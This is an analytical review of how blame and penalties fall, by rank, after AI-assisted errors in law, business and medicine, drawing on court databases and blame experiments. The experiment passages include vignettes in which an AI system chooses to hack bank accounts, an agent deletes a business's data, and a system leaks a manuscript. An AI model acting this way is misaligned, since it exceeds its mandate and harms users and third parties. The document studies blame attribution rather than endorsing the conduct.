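According to the Financial Times, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president at Amazon, also wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon called accounts of new approval requirements false. Both accounts could be accurate if Treadwell described a plan that Amazon later dropped, but it is unclear whether the rule ever took effect.

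Under a rule like this, the junior no longer has to decide alone whether to trust the tool, and an experienced engineer is more likely to recognise a dangerous command. The rule also makes the senior engineer answerable, much like a lawyer who signs a brief. But Thomas Fleming reviewed the filing in *Cassata* and still missed its invented cases. Approval helps only if the reviewer has time to study the change, and AI tools can produce changes faster than people can read them. Several Amazon engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their teams with more urgent incidents each day, though the company disputes that the cuts caused more outages.

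A rule based on rank also leaves senior engineers' own AI-assisted changes unchecked, just as the false citations that a partner added in *Johnson v. Dunn* went unchecked. After the December outage, AWS introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. As Amazon describes it, this review does not depend on the engineer's rank, so it is better suited to a tool that can mislead experienced people too.

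| Case | Rank | Who used the tool | Who approved the work | Public explanation | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | Partner responsible for the report | Unnamed staff | Not disclosed | Review processes not followed | A$97,587 repaid; partner reportedly retiring; unknown number of staff disciplined |
| West Midlands Police | Chief constable | A staff member, allegedly | A senior officer led the drafting; the chief may have had oversight | First a Google search, then Copilot | Chief retired; five people under investigation |
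| KPMG Australia (misconduct, not error) | Partner | The partner | Nobody; it was a test | Breach of firm policy | Fine of about A$10,000 and a resit |
| Ars Technica | Senior reporter | The reporter | Not disclosed | Isolated breach of policy | Fired |
| New York Times book review | Freelancer | The freelancer | Not disclosed | Serious violation of standards | Paper ended the relationship |
| New York Times Canada article | Bureau chief | The bureau chief | Not disclosed | Reporter should have checked the output | Correction; no penalty announced |
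| King Features reading list | Freelancer | The freelancer | Sun-Times editors did not review it | Undisclosed AI use against policy | King Features ended the relationship |
| Mediahuis | Former editor-in-chief and executive | The executive | Not disclosed | He admitted using AI to help write | Suspended |
| AWS, December 2025 | Engineers, rank unknown | The engineers | No mandatory review | User error and access controls | Peer review added; no discipline announced |
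| Amazon shopping site, March 2026 | Engineer, rank unknown | The engineer | Not disclosed | User error after wrong AI advice | Guidance updated; no discipline announced |

### Why this evidence is weak

The table's column for who approved the work has the most blanks, although it matters most for comparing juniors with supervisors. Employers can decline to answer a journalist's questions, whereas a judge can order a supervising lawyer to explain what they read, as Kang ordered Webb to do.

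Employers can also change their account before anyone outside sees it. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for Amazon's March meeting. The first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted that reference before the meeting. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether the deletion was a correction or an attempt to avoid embarrassment.

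Departures are especially hard to interpret because an employer and employee can agree to keep the terms private, and "retiring" may describe a dismissal, a negotiated exit or a plan made years earlier. In November 2026 the Belgian newspaper Le Soir quietly parted with a journalist who had allegedly used AI improperly in dozens of articles, according to van den Broeck (2026), in *Le Soir betrapt journalist op ongeoorloofd gebruik van AI*. The paper also removed the articles from its website. Few readers would have known about the case if another news outlet had not reported it.

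The known cases are also a biased sample of ranks. An academic exposed Deloitte's errors, and journalists exposed Vandermeersch's. In Wyoming in 2024, the governor's staff learned only from another journalist's call that a local reporter's stories contained invented quotations attributed to the governor (Fortune, 2024). Internal documents have no outside readers to catch their errors. National news also covers a chief constable's retirement but not a trainee's dismissal, so press reports probably overstate how often senior people face consequences.

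Collecting more reports would not solve these problems. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) gathered 9,705 entries from three databases of AI incidents and classified the responses in 6,893 of them, using categories that include legal action, compensation and denial. But each entry relies on a single media article, and the study did not check whether organisations had done what the articles reported. Its data would therefore not show whether an employer that promised to discipline staff had done so.

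### Reviewing errors without blame

Many software companies investigate failures with a "blameless post-mortem", an approach with roots in aviation safety. The people involved reconstruct what happened and what each of them knew at the time. They ask why each decision seemed reasonable, then change the tools, permissions or procedures that allowed the failure. The organisation agrees not to punish honest mistakes, because people who expect punishment have a reason to hide what they know.

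Several AI cases support that reasoning. Schwartz in *Mata*, Renfer in North Carolina and Lee in Ontario all gave misleading accounts that made their positions worse. In a no-blame review, Ars Technica would have asked why a reporter was writing while ill and whether anyone compared quotations with their source before publication. Firing Edwards may deter other reporters from using ChatGPT carelessly, but it does not add a check on future articles.

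The approach suits honest mistakes better than dishonesty. It would be a poor way to deal with the KPMG partner, who broke a rule to pass a test, or with an official who knowingly misled Parliament. It can also leave victims dissatisfied. Shambaugh and the Maccabi supporters had good reason to want a public explanation, which a confidential review would not give them.

Amazon says that for more than two decades it has used a similar process, called Correction of Error, in which staff review incidents together to learn from them, whatever the effect on customers. Amazon does not promise that nobody will be disciplined. It has not named any engineer in its public statements, but it repeatedly uses the phrase "user error", which fits awkwardly with an approach that looks for causes beyond the individual.

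There is little public evidence on whether companies that say they follow this approach apply it equally to junior and senior staff. Amazon has not published the reviews of either incident or said whether any engineer or manager lost pay or promotion. Roytburg reports that Amazon had been pushing its engineers to adopt AI tools, yet in its statements the company discusses an engineer's mistake and a badly configured role, not the executives' decisions about how quickly to introduce the tools. A review that spares the engineer from punishment but never examines those decisions protects the executives more than the engineer, because the executives avoid scrutiny as well as blame.

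## What counts of cases show about rank

Court decisions give a fuller picture of who faces consequences than news reports do, because judges write about obscure lawyers as well as prominent ones. Courts have issued more than 2,000 decisions on AI-generated falsehoods. Researchers have sorted these decisions by type of party, size of firm and size of fine, but not by seniority in any of the main counts.

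### How Charlotin's database works

Most of these counts start from Damien Charlotin's database, which he began in April 2025 when he noticed how little data existed on invented legal material. By 23 November 2026 he had found 2,334 cases, using referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags the details (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). His coverage is strongest for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain.

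Charlotin includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that someone relied on hallucinated material. He also includes a few decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. Many entries record only a warning, so the total is not a count of punishments.

The columns cover the court, date, AI tool, type of error, outcome and any monetary penalty. Another column gives the type of party that used AI, such as "Lawyer", "Pro Se Litigant", "Expert" or "Judge". There is no column for rank, so a first-year associate and a managing partner both appear as "Lawyer".

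The notes in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* sometimes mention rank. In *Nexgen Pathology Services v. Darcueil Duncan*, a 2025 case in Trinidad and Tobago, a lawyer blamed invented authorities on a junior research assistant's Google searches and admitted supervising the assistant poorly. The party column lists only "Lawyer", so a count based on that column would miss the assistant.

AI may not have caused every error in the database. In a Missouri insurance case, a judge rejected the explanation that typing mistakes and poor eyesight had produced false citations, but later accepted a technical audit that pointed to human error. Charlotin still lists the case but mentions the audit. The AI tool used is also usually unknown. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026 and found that 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers gave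 the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified".

The number of new cases worldwide fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools, but part of it may disappear as he finds more decisions. The database grew by 150 cases between 12 October and 23 November, but Robert reports only 117 fourth-quarter cases so far, so some of the additions were probably older.

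### Totals by type of party

Self-represented litigants account for about three in five American entries. Of the 1,492 entries Vaquill AI counted, 885 involved self-represented litigants, 587 involved lawyers, and about 20 involved only experts, judges or others. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) had reported almost the same proportions in July. The agreement suggests that both counts were correct, but both used Charlotin's data, so it is not independent evidence.

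*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) covers a separate British collection kept by the barrister Matthew Lee. He provisionally classes 64% of the entries as self-represented, a category that includes lawyers who represent themselves. A lawyer with decades of experience can therefore be counted with someone who has never been to court.

| Count | Entries | Self-represented | Lawyers | Others or unclear |
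|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langham: US, January 2025 to 27 July 2026 | 1,192 | 713 (60%) | 464 (39%) | 15 (1%) |
| Vaquill AI: US, all years to 12 October 2026 | 1,492 | 885 (59%) | 587 (39%) | About 20 (1%) |
| Matthew Lee: UK, to October 2026 | 100 | 64 (64%) | 18 (18%) | 18 (18%) |

These shares do not show that self-represented people make errors more often than lawyers, because they do not account for how many documents each group filed with the help of AI. The number of self-represented litigants may also be changing, since *The New Pro Se* (2026) suggests that generative AI could affect whether a person with a grievance decides to sue. If it leads more people to sue without a lawyer, the number of false citations they file could rise even if each litigant became more careful.

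In Langham's figures, the share of cases with a monetary sanction fell from 18.5% in 2025 to 8.7% in the first seven months of 2026, and the share referred to disciplinary bodies fell from 11.3% to 3.1%. These declines don't support her claim that judges' patience has "evaporated", but they don't prove that judges became more lenient either, because many of the newer entries were orders to explain an error, and a penalty could still follow.

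Vaquill AI found that 158 of the American entries involving lawyers list a sum of money, with a median of $3,000. These sums include both fines and opponents' legal fees. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* found at least 24 monetary sanctions against self-represented litigants in the database. Charlotin warned that the hallucination is often only one reason for such a penalty, since many of these litigants also file abusive lawsuits. A larger penalty may therefore reflect a person's history in court more than the AI error.

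### Pfefferkorn's study of firm size

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn used the database to find out what kinds of lawyers were filing documents with AI errors. She downloaded the American cases on 9 October 2025 and kept those involving lawyers, paralegals or federal defenders. After removing a duplicate and two cases that actually involved self-represented litigants, she had 114 cases, decided between June 2023 and October 2025. She identified the lawyers from the court orders, then looked up the size of their firms. When a lawyer had no website, she sometimes had to guess that they worked alone.

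Some cases involved several firms, so she counted 129 firms and government offices in all. She left out the other firms in a case if the judge faulted only one firm's lawyer.

| Size of practice | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Solo | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26 to 100 lawyers | 4 | 3.1% |
| 101 to 700 lawyers | 5 | 3.9% |
| More than 1,000 lawyers | 2 | 1.6% |
| Government | 2 | 1.6% |

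Nearly 90% of the practices in Pfefferkorn's sample had no more than 25 lawyers. Most American lawyers in private practice work in small firms, so this is not strong evidence that small firms are more careless. In 2005, about half of these lawyers were in solo practice and about three-quarters were in practices of no more than 20 lawyers, according to the American Bar Foundation. By that rough comparison, solo lawyers appear in the sample about as often as expected from their share of private practice, and small firms appear somewhat more often than expected.

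The comparison is rough because the older figures include lawyers who never go to court. Someone who drafts contracts at a large firm has almost no chance of appearing in the database. A better base rate would be each type of firm's share of court filings, or ideally of filings prepared with AI.

Small firms may still have a higher error rate. Pfefferkorn points to heavy workloads and a lack of support staff, and Schwartz in *Mata* turned to ChatGPT partly because his firm had limited access to federal cases. Plaintiffs' lawyers filed the errors in 56% of her cases and defendants' lawyers in 31%. If plaintiffs' lawyers tend to work in smaller firms, the effect of firm size would be hard to separate from the effect of the kind of work they do.

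Half of the practices in the sample have only one lawyer, so they can't show how a firm divides blame between senior and junior lawyers. A solo practitioner chooses the tool, writes the brief, checks it and signs it. That person may have thirty years' experience, like Jisuh Lee in Toronto, or almost none. Pfefferkorn mentions experience only in passing, noting that one of five lawyers who appeared in more than one case had joined the bar in 2024.

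### Rodriguez's tables of sanctions

*Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) lists 50 federal rulings, from June 2023 to November 2025, on whether to sanction lawyers under Rule 11 for hallucinated material. Judges imposed Rule 11 sanctions in 43 of them, including a fine in 31. In two of the other seven, they used different powers instead.

Fines on individual lawyers ranged from $250 to $7,500. Awards of the opponent's legal fees reached $85,567.75. The fines did not closely follow the number of invented cases. One lawyer was fined $1,000 for nine such cases, though he also had to pay about $6,460 of the other side's costs, while another was fined $2,000 for two.

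At least one fine in the table has since changed. Rodriguez lists $7,500 for *Davis v. Marion County*, in which a lawyer cited two non-existent cases. According to Charlotin's database, the magistrate judge had only suggested a higher sanction, and the court imposed $2,000 in May 2026. A study of rank would need to track each case to its final penalty, particularly if senior lawyers can better afford to challenge one.

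Rodriguez notes that fines can depend on a lawyer's role, citing *Wadsworth*, where the drafter paid three times as much as each of the two colleagues. But his table gives only the total fine and the number of lawyers who shared it. It lists just five cases up to mid-October 2025 in which judges fined more than one lawyer, too few to show how judges usually divide blame between colleagues.

He finds that judges are inconsistent, partly because federal appeals courts disagree about which legal test applies when a judge raises the problem. Most ask whether a reasonable lawyer would have filed the document. The Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits require conduct "akin to contempt", and the Second Circuit, which covers New York, requires bad faith, the standard applied in *Mata*.

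The bad-faith test can excuse a lawyer who trusts a distinguished colleague. In *United States v. Cohen*, Michael Cohen's lawyer filed a motion citing three non-existent cases. Cohen had supplied them, but the lawyer believed that another lawyer with an excellent reputation had found them. The judge considered this extreme carelessness at most and imposed no sanction. A court in Louisiana, where the reasonable-lawyer test applies, fined another lawyer $1,000 for citing three non-existent cases. Someone who compared junior and senior lawyers without considering which court heard each case could mistake this difference in law for a difference in treatment by rank.

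### Rodriguez's proposed changes to Rule 11

Rodriguez wants the committee that drafts Rule 11 to explain what a reasonable inquiry into AI output requires. He thinks lawyers should at least confirm that each authority exists and supports the point, and review the AI's arguments for logic and merit. They should not be able to delegate this duty to a colleague or a machine. He would also apply the reasonable-lawyer test everywhere, which would remove the excuse that worked in *Cohen*, even for a junior who trusted an eminent partner.

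His third proposal would end the 21-day period for withdrawing a document without penalty when the document contains AI hallucinations. He imagines a lawyer, Hillary, who discovers that her opponent, Hal, has cited fake cases. She has to warn Hal and wait before asking for sanctions. If Hal withdraws the citations in time, he avoids sanctions, she can't recover the cost of her research, and he can do it again in his next brief.

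California's SB 574, by contrast, allows the 21-day period even when the judge raises the problem. This gives a lawyer a reason to correct a mistake quickly, but Rodriguez's approach creates a stronger reason to check before filing. A compromise would be to allow the period once and refuse it to anyone who repeats the error.

Finally, Rodriguez would let judges award legal fees when they raise the problem themselves. Rule 11 now allows fee awards only when the opponent asks for sanctions. The change would help people who spend time looking for cases that don't exist, but it would not settle whether the firm or the junior lawyer should ultimately pay.

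Rodriguez takes the growing number of cases as evidence that existing sanctions do not deter lawyers. The growth is weak evidence, because many more lawyers were using AI by 2025. For the same reason, the fall in cases during 2026 does not show that sanctions have started to work. Errors per AI-assisted filing would be a better measure, but none of these sources includes it.

### Firm size, experience and role

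Firm size is a poor substitute for rank because large firms employ many juniors and most solo lawyers have nobody above them. Years in practice are a better guide to experience, but not to authority. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, Cranford held the rank of counsel but did not check citations that his supervisors had added.

A lawyer's role on a particular filing may matter more than rank. The same partner can draft one brief, review another and only sign a third. Judges usually punish people for what they did in that role, so they could appear harsher on juniors in a study that recorded only job titles, simply because juniors do more of the drafting.

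| Source | Firm size | Years in practice | Role on the filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin's database | No | No | Sometimes, in the notes |
| Pfefferkorn | Yes | One passing mention | No |
| Rodriguez | No | No | One example; otherwise only the number of lawyers fined |

### How errors drop out before anyone counts them

An error enters the database only if someone makes it, someone notices it, someone raises it with the court, a judge writes about it and Charlotin finds the decision. Rank can affect every stage except perhaps the last.

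Junior lawyers may make more errors simply because they use AI more, even if they are as careful with each task as senior lawyers. In a survey by the news service Law360 Pulse, 96% of summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% in 2025 (cited in Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). In another survey by the same service, from early 2025, 54% of lawyers at private firms used generative AI at work (cited in Rodriguez).

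Colleagues catch some errors before filing, and they probably catch a larger share of juniors' errors than of seniors'. Suppose associates put 1,000 invented cases into their drafts and partners put in 500. If reviewers remove 60% of the associates' errors but only 10% of the partners', 400 associate errors and 450 partner errors will reach the courts. Anyone who counted only the errors in court filings would conclude that partners were the bigger source of errors, although associates had made twice as many.

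Once a document is filed, the opponent may not notice the error, particularly if they have no lawyer, and the judge may miss it too. Rodriguez describes a Georgia divorce case in which a trial judge signed an order, prepared by the husband's lawyer, that relied on non-existent cases. The error was discovered only because the wife appealed. In *Lacey*, Judge Michael Wilner admitted that the fake authorities had persuaded or at least intrigued him until he tried to look them up.

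Opponents who do notice may never tell the judge. If they use the Rule 11 procedure and the lawyer withdraws the document within 21 days, there may be no ruling to count. Rodriguez lists all 50 of his rulings as proceedings the court itself began. Firms with enough staff to answer an opponent's letter quickly may therefore appear in the counts less often than slower firms that make the same number of errors. Rodriguez's proposal to abolish the 21-day period would probably bring more errors before judges, so recorded cases could rise even if lawyers became more careful.

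Judges can also ignore a false citation or deal with it briefly at a hearing. When they do write about it, they may name only the person who signed the filing. If that person is a junior, someone counting cases would wrongly conclude that the junior had acted alone.

Some decisions never reach the database. In July 2025, when Charlotin had found 206 cases, he told NPR that he suspected there were "many, many, many more" (MPR News, 2025). Decisions that attract press coverage or appear in searchable databases are easier to find, so the count may over-represent cases involving well-known lawyers and large firms.

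### Two studies of scientific retractions

Research on retracted scientific papers shows how a study might properly compare ranks. Journals retract papers, or publicly withdraw them, because of errors or misconduct. Two studies from before ChatGPT measured how retractions affected authors' reputations by counting citations to their earlier, unretracted papers. They compared the change with citations to similar work unaffected by a retraction. If an author's earlier papers fell from 100 citations a year to 95 while comparable papers rose from 100 to 105, the estimated loss would be ten citations a year rather than five.

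In *The Career Effects of Scandal* (2017), Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger found that citations to university faculty members' earlier work fell by about 10% on average after a retraction. When the retraction involved fraud or misconduct, the drop was larger for eminent scientists than for less distinguished ones. The study found no evidence of a difference by status after honest mistakes.

Jin, Jones and colleagues reached a different result in *The Reverse Matthew Effect* (2019). Under the Matthew effect, famous scientists tend to receive most of the credit for joint work. The study found that blame for joint work tended to fall on less eminent co-authors, who lost many citations, especially if they had worked with someone eminent. Eminent co-authors lost few.

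The studies differ partly because they compared different people. Azoulay and colleagues compared eminent faculty members with less distinguished ones, often on different papers. Jin and colleagues looked at how a loss was divided within a team. A famous professor might lose more than a little-known professor on another paper but less than a junior co-author on the same paper.

Readers also know different things in each situation. If a team's paper turns out to be wrong and nobody explains who was responsible, readers may trust the professor because of their long record and suspect the junior author. A finding of fraud gives readers stronger evidence against a particular person, and an eminent scientist has more reputation to lose. This explanation is plausible, but neither study observed what individual readers thought.

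The same thing could happen with AI errors in court. A study that compared partners in some cases with associates in others might find that partners receive larger fines, while a study of partners and associates who worked on the same brief might find that the associates suffer more, and both could be correct. Citations also measure reputation rather than formal punishment, so neither retraction study can be used to predict how a judge or an employer would treat a junior lawyer.

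### What a better dataset would contain

Researchers could start with a random sample of court filings instead of a list of scandals. They could check every citation with software, then have people look up the ones it could not match. This would find errors that no opponent or judge had noticed and provide the missing base rate. Free Law Project, which published Hicks's article, already builds free tools for checking AI's legal work against real court records.

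The sample would have to be large. If one filing in 200 contained an invented case, 20,000 filings would include about 100 with invented cases. If half of those came from solo lawyers, as in Pfefferkorn's sample, only about 50 would allow a comparison between colleagues of different rank.

For each faulty filing, and for a comparison group without errors, researchers would need a record for each person who worked on it.

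| What to record | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Who used AI, drafted, checked, approved and signed | Whether judges treat people in the same role alike |
| Each person's job title and years in practice | Whether authority or experience affects the penalty |
| Who chose the tool and set the deadline, and who had access to a legal database | Whether responsibility follows control over the error |
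| Firm size, type of case and court | Whether an apparent effect of rank has another cause |
| Whether anyone caught the error before filing | How well reviewers check junior and senior work |
| Court, regulatory and employment consequences, including none, over several years | Who suffers most after the court case ends |

Public records could supply much of this information, including signatures, court orders and the dates lawyers joined the bar. The hardest things to find out would be who set the deadline and what happened to each person's job. Firms have little reason to reveal either, so researchers would probably have to promise confidentiality, or a regulator would have to require firms to disclose it.

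An easier first step would be to add each lawyer's year of admission, job title and role to the 587 American entries that Vaquill AI counted. Researchers could then compare penalties for lawyers of different ranks who did the same thing. The data would still omit partners whom no judge had asked about.

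## Experiments and surveys on whom people blame

Experimenters can change one detail of a story, such as who made an error (a partner or a junior, a chatbot or a colleague), and keep the rest the same. Court records cannot show how a judge would have treated the same error if someone or something else had made it.

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) tested whether people hold a human more responsible for a team's mistake when the other team member is an AI system. They ran four experiments with 1,801 online participants in total. Participants read about two team members who processed loan applications at a bank. An internal investigation found that the team had made a mistake, but the story did not reveal which member had caused it. Participants divided responsibility using sliders from 0 to 100, where higher numbers assigned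 more to the human. Some judged an employee they had read about, and others imagined being the employee.

| Mistake | Whom participants judged | Human's score with an AI partner | Human's score with a human partner | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending | Themselves | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| Falsified financial information | An employee | About 65 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| Wrong file numbers | An employee | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
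| Loans that clients could not repay | Themselves | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| Discriminatory lending (repeat) | An employee | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
| Discriminatory lending (repeat) | Themselves | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. Researchers often call a d of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

People gave themselves less than half the responsibility when their partner was human, as people often do when something goes wrong. They took on 7 to 10 points more when the partner was an AI, although nothing in the story suggested they had done anything wrong. In the first experiment, their share was still slightly below half.

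There was also a lot of disagreement that the averages don't show. In the story about falsified information, most scores for two human colleagues were close to an even split, while the scores for the human with an AI partner were about twice as spread out. Two managers at the same bank could easily reach opposite conclusions about an employee who had worked with an AI system.

Nyilasy and colleagues think people blame the human because they see the AI system as less autonomous, meaning less free to choose what it does. In the second experiment, ratings of autonomy accounted statistically for about 44% of the effect. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have been justifying their earlier answer.

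### When the AI system chooses the method

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tests autonomy better because it varies how much the AI system decides. In most of its stories, a user gives an AI system an instruction, and the system then hacks hundreds of bank accounts. In one version, the user orders the hacking. In another, he asks only for money, and the system picks the method. In a third, he only mentions his political ambitions, and the system decides both to seek money and to steal it.

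About 50 to 80 people in Britain and the United States read each version. They rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so blaming one party more did not require blaming another less.

| Story | User's blame | AI system's blame | Developer's blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 87 | 47 | Not in the story |
| User asks for money; AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 | Not in the story |
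| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 | Not in the story |
| User orders the hacking; developer had ignored test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| User asks for money; developer had not tested properly | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| AI asks for money; human chooses hacking | 94 | 26 | Not in the story |

People blamed the AI system more than the user when the system had chosen the illegal method. This seems to contradict the bank-loan experiments, but Carro and Lagnado stated who had decided what, while Nyilasy and colleagues left the cause of the mistake open, so their participants may have assumed that the human was in charge. Both sets of results fit the idea that people blame whoever they think made the choice.

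People still blamed humans more than AI systems for the same choice. A human who decided to hack the bank after a vague request received 94 points of blame, compared with 74 for an AI system that did so.

Adding a careless developer to the story reduced the user's blame only when the AI system had chosen the method. In that case, the user's blame fell from 50 to 36, or about 0.4 standard deviations, while the AI system's hardly changed. A user who had ordered the crime was blamed no less when the developer was careless.

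The evidence for this drop is fairly weak. Carro and Lagnado compared groups from two separate studies, and the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.044). The story with the developer also said that Brown had left the system unsupervised while he went grocery shopping, but that detail should have made him look worse, so it probably did not cause the drop.

A fifth study had no developer but described the AI system as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Blame for the user, Brown, fell to 28, even lower than with the developer, although Brown made the same request in all three versions. This is another reason for caution, because readers may blame each party less when a story has more parties, whether or not the added ones did anything wrong.

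### Mock jurors who could not blame the AI

Nobody can fine or dismiss an AI system, even if they blame it for an error. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied where that blame goes by asking 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases of accidental harm. In the four cases, someone used a cloned voice in a fake kidnapping, a man followed an AI-written diet plan from a friend, an editor gave an author's manuscript to an AI system that leaked it, and an AI agent deleted a business's data.

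The jurors first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, the user and the system. Of the 190 jurors who passed comprehension checks in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the system some fault at least once. Nguyen and colleagues then told all the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three parties.

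Three jurors in the manuscript case began with identical answers and then did quite different things with the system's 15%.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, juror 1 | 10% | 55% | 35% | Removed |
| Second answer, juror 2 | 12% | 47% | 41% | Removed |
| Second answer, juror 3 | 25% | 30% | 45% | Removed |

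Juror 1 gave all the system's share to the company that deployed it. Juror 2 kept the other three parties' shares in roughly the same proportions as before. Juror 3 increased the author's and editor's shares and reduced the company's, even though the company's product had leaked the manuscript.

Nguyen and colleagues define "blame leakage" as the system's share of blame going to the victim or user instead of the deployer. By their broad measure, which counts jurors 2 and 3, leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI system (73%). Blame increased for the user alone in 31 of these, the victim alone in 23, and both in 17. A stricter measure counts only jurors like juror 3, who gave the victim or user more than a proportional increase. By that measure, leakage occurred in 26 of 95 answers (27%).

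The 73% figure measures how often the deployer would escape part of the system's share. The 27% figure is better evidence that jurors had come to judge the user or victim more harshly, because juror 2 had not changed their view of how the three compared. Even the 27% may be too high. No group answered twice with the AI system still available, so some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency.

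The pattern resembles a moral crumple zone, although the users in these cases may have had a good deal of control. The editor, for example, chose to give the manuscript to an AI system.

### Liability cliffs

In a civil case, small changes in the percentages of fault a juror assigns can have large financial effects. Suppose a victim loses $100,000 and the jury finds them 49% at fault. In many American states, the victim can recover $51,000. But in some states, victims recover nothing once their share of the fault reaches 50%, so one more percentage point would cost this victim the $51,000. Nguyen and colleagues call such a threshold a liability cliff.

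The study tested four rules with cliffs, which are levels of fault at which liability changes abruptly. Under two of the rules, victims lose all compensation, either once they reach 50% fault or once they have any fault. Under the other two, defendants can become liable for another defendant's share as well as their own, either once they have any fault or once they have at least 51%. These last two rules matter most when the other defendant cannot pay.

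Nguyen and colleagues tested whether jurors who disliked the result of a cliff would adjust their percentages to avoid it. They taught about two-thirds of the jurors a rule with a cliff and the rest only rules without one. All the jurors then divided the fault a third time, while an on-screen calculator showed how much each party would pay or receive.

Among jurors who had learned about a cliff, only 3.9% of answers (10 of 258) crossed it, and nine of those ten crossings helped the victim. Among the other jurors, whose answers the researchers compared with the same thresholds, 2.3% (3 of 131) crossed. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect by itself, but together they raised the share of answers on the victim's side of the cliff by an estimated 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

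Jurors who moved a party's share of fault across a threshold that changed who paid did not mention the money when they explained why. One lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, exactly enough to restore compensation, and called it "a small adjustment". Another raised the deployer's fault from 10% to 51%, exactly enough to make it liable for the user's share. That juror assumed the deployer had assured the user that the manuscript would be safe, which was not in the case description.

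The small effect is reassuring, but many of the mock jurors had little reason to move their answers across the cutoff. Under the rule that bars any victim who is at all to blame, only 23% of answers started in the range the researchers considered close enough to the cutoff for a good test. For the 51% rule, the data are compatible with an effect of nearly 15 percentage points. Real jurors, who meet an injured person in court, might also feel more pressure to change their numbers.

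### Professionals who reject AI advice

Most lawyers in the citation cases got into trouble because they trusted false AI output. A professional can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct output.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 laypeople judged lawsuits against a radiologist. In one lawsuit, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI. The share was 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleeding, and nearly 75% when the AI system had found it and the radiologist had disagreed.

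The radiologist therefore lost almost 20 percentage points of support when the AI reading was correct, although the radiologist's own mistake was the same. This may be partly reasonable, because a doctor who has received a warning has more reason to look again. But Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suspects that people also assume AI "gets everything perfect". In the version where both the radiologist and the AI missed the bleeding, support for the patient fell from half to a third when participants learned how often the AI system's negative results were wrong.

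A radiologist can also reduce the blame by reading the scan twice. The follow-up experiment, *The radiologist-AI workflow and the risk of medical malpractice claims* (2026), had 282 participants, according to its preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of them found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. The patient suffered the same harm in both versions. AJMC (2026), a health-care news site, notes that a second reading might not help when the AI system has also missed the problem.

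Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, examined treatment decisions instead of scans. Participants read about a cancer patient whose chemotherapy harmed her. The hospital's AI system had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and her doctor had accepted or rejected that advice. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

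When the AI system recommended the standard dose, 1,202 American adults rated doctors who accepted the advice 5.45 on average and those who rejected it 4.74, a difference of just over 0.4 standard deviations. When it recommended the unusual dose, they rated accepting and rejecting it about equally. An AI recommendation thus seems to strengthen the case for giving the standard dose without obliging doctors to follow unusual advice.

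These results give professionals a reason to agree with AI systems even when they have doubts, which could lead to more errors like those in *Mata*. The follow-up experiment suggests that being able to prove they checked independently is a better defence. Judges who follow the *Mattox* framework already look for this proof.

### The missing experiment on rank

None of these experiments varied the rank of the person who used the AI system, and it is unclear whether anyone has published one that does. The nearest evidence is research by Cheung and colleagues, cited by Carro and Lagnado, in which one person told another to do something harmful. Participants generally saw the person who carried it out as the cause. If people think the same way about offices, they might blame a junior who files a false brief more than the partner who ordered it.

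But people also tend to excuse someone who had little choice. Nyilasy and colleagues cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which executives took more of the blame than mechanics who acted under pressure from them. These two tendencies conflict for a junior lawyer on a tight deadline, and only an experiment on rank could show which is stronger.

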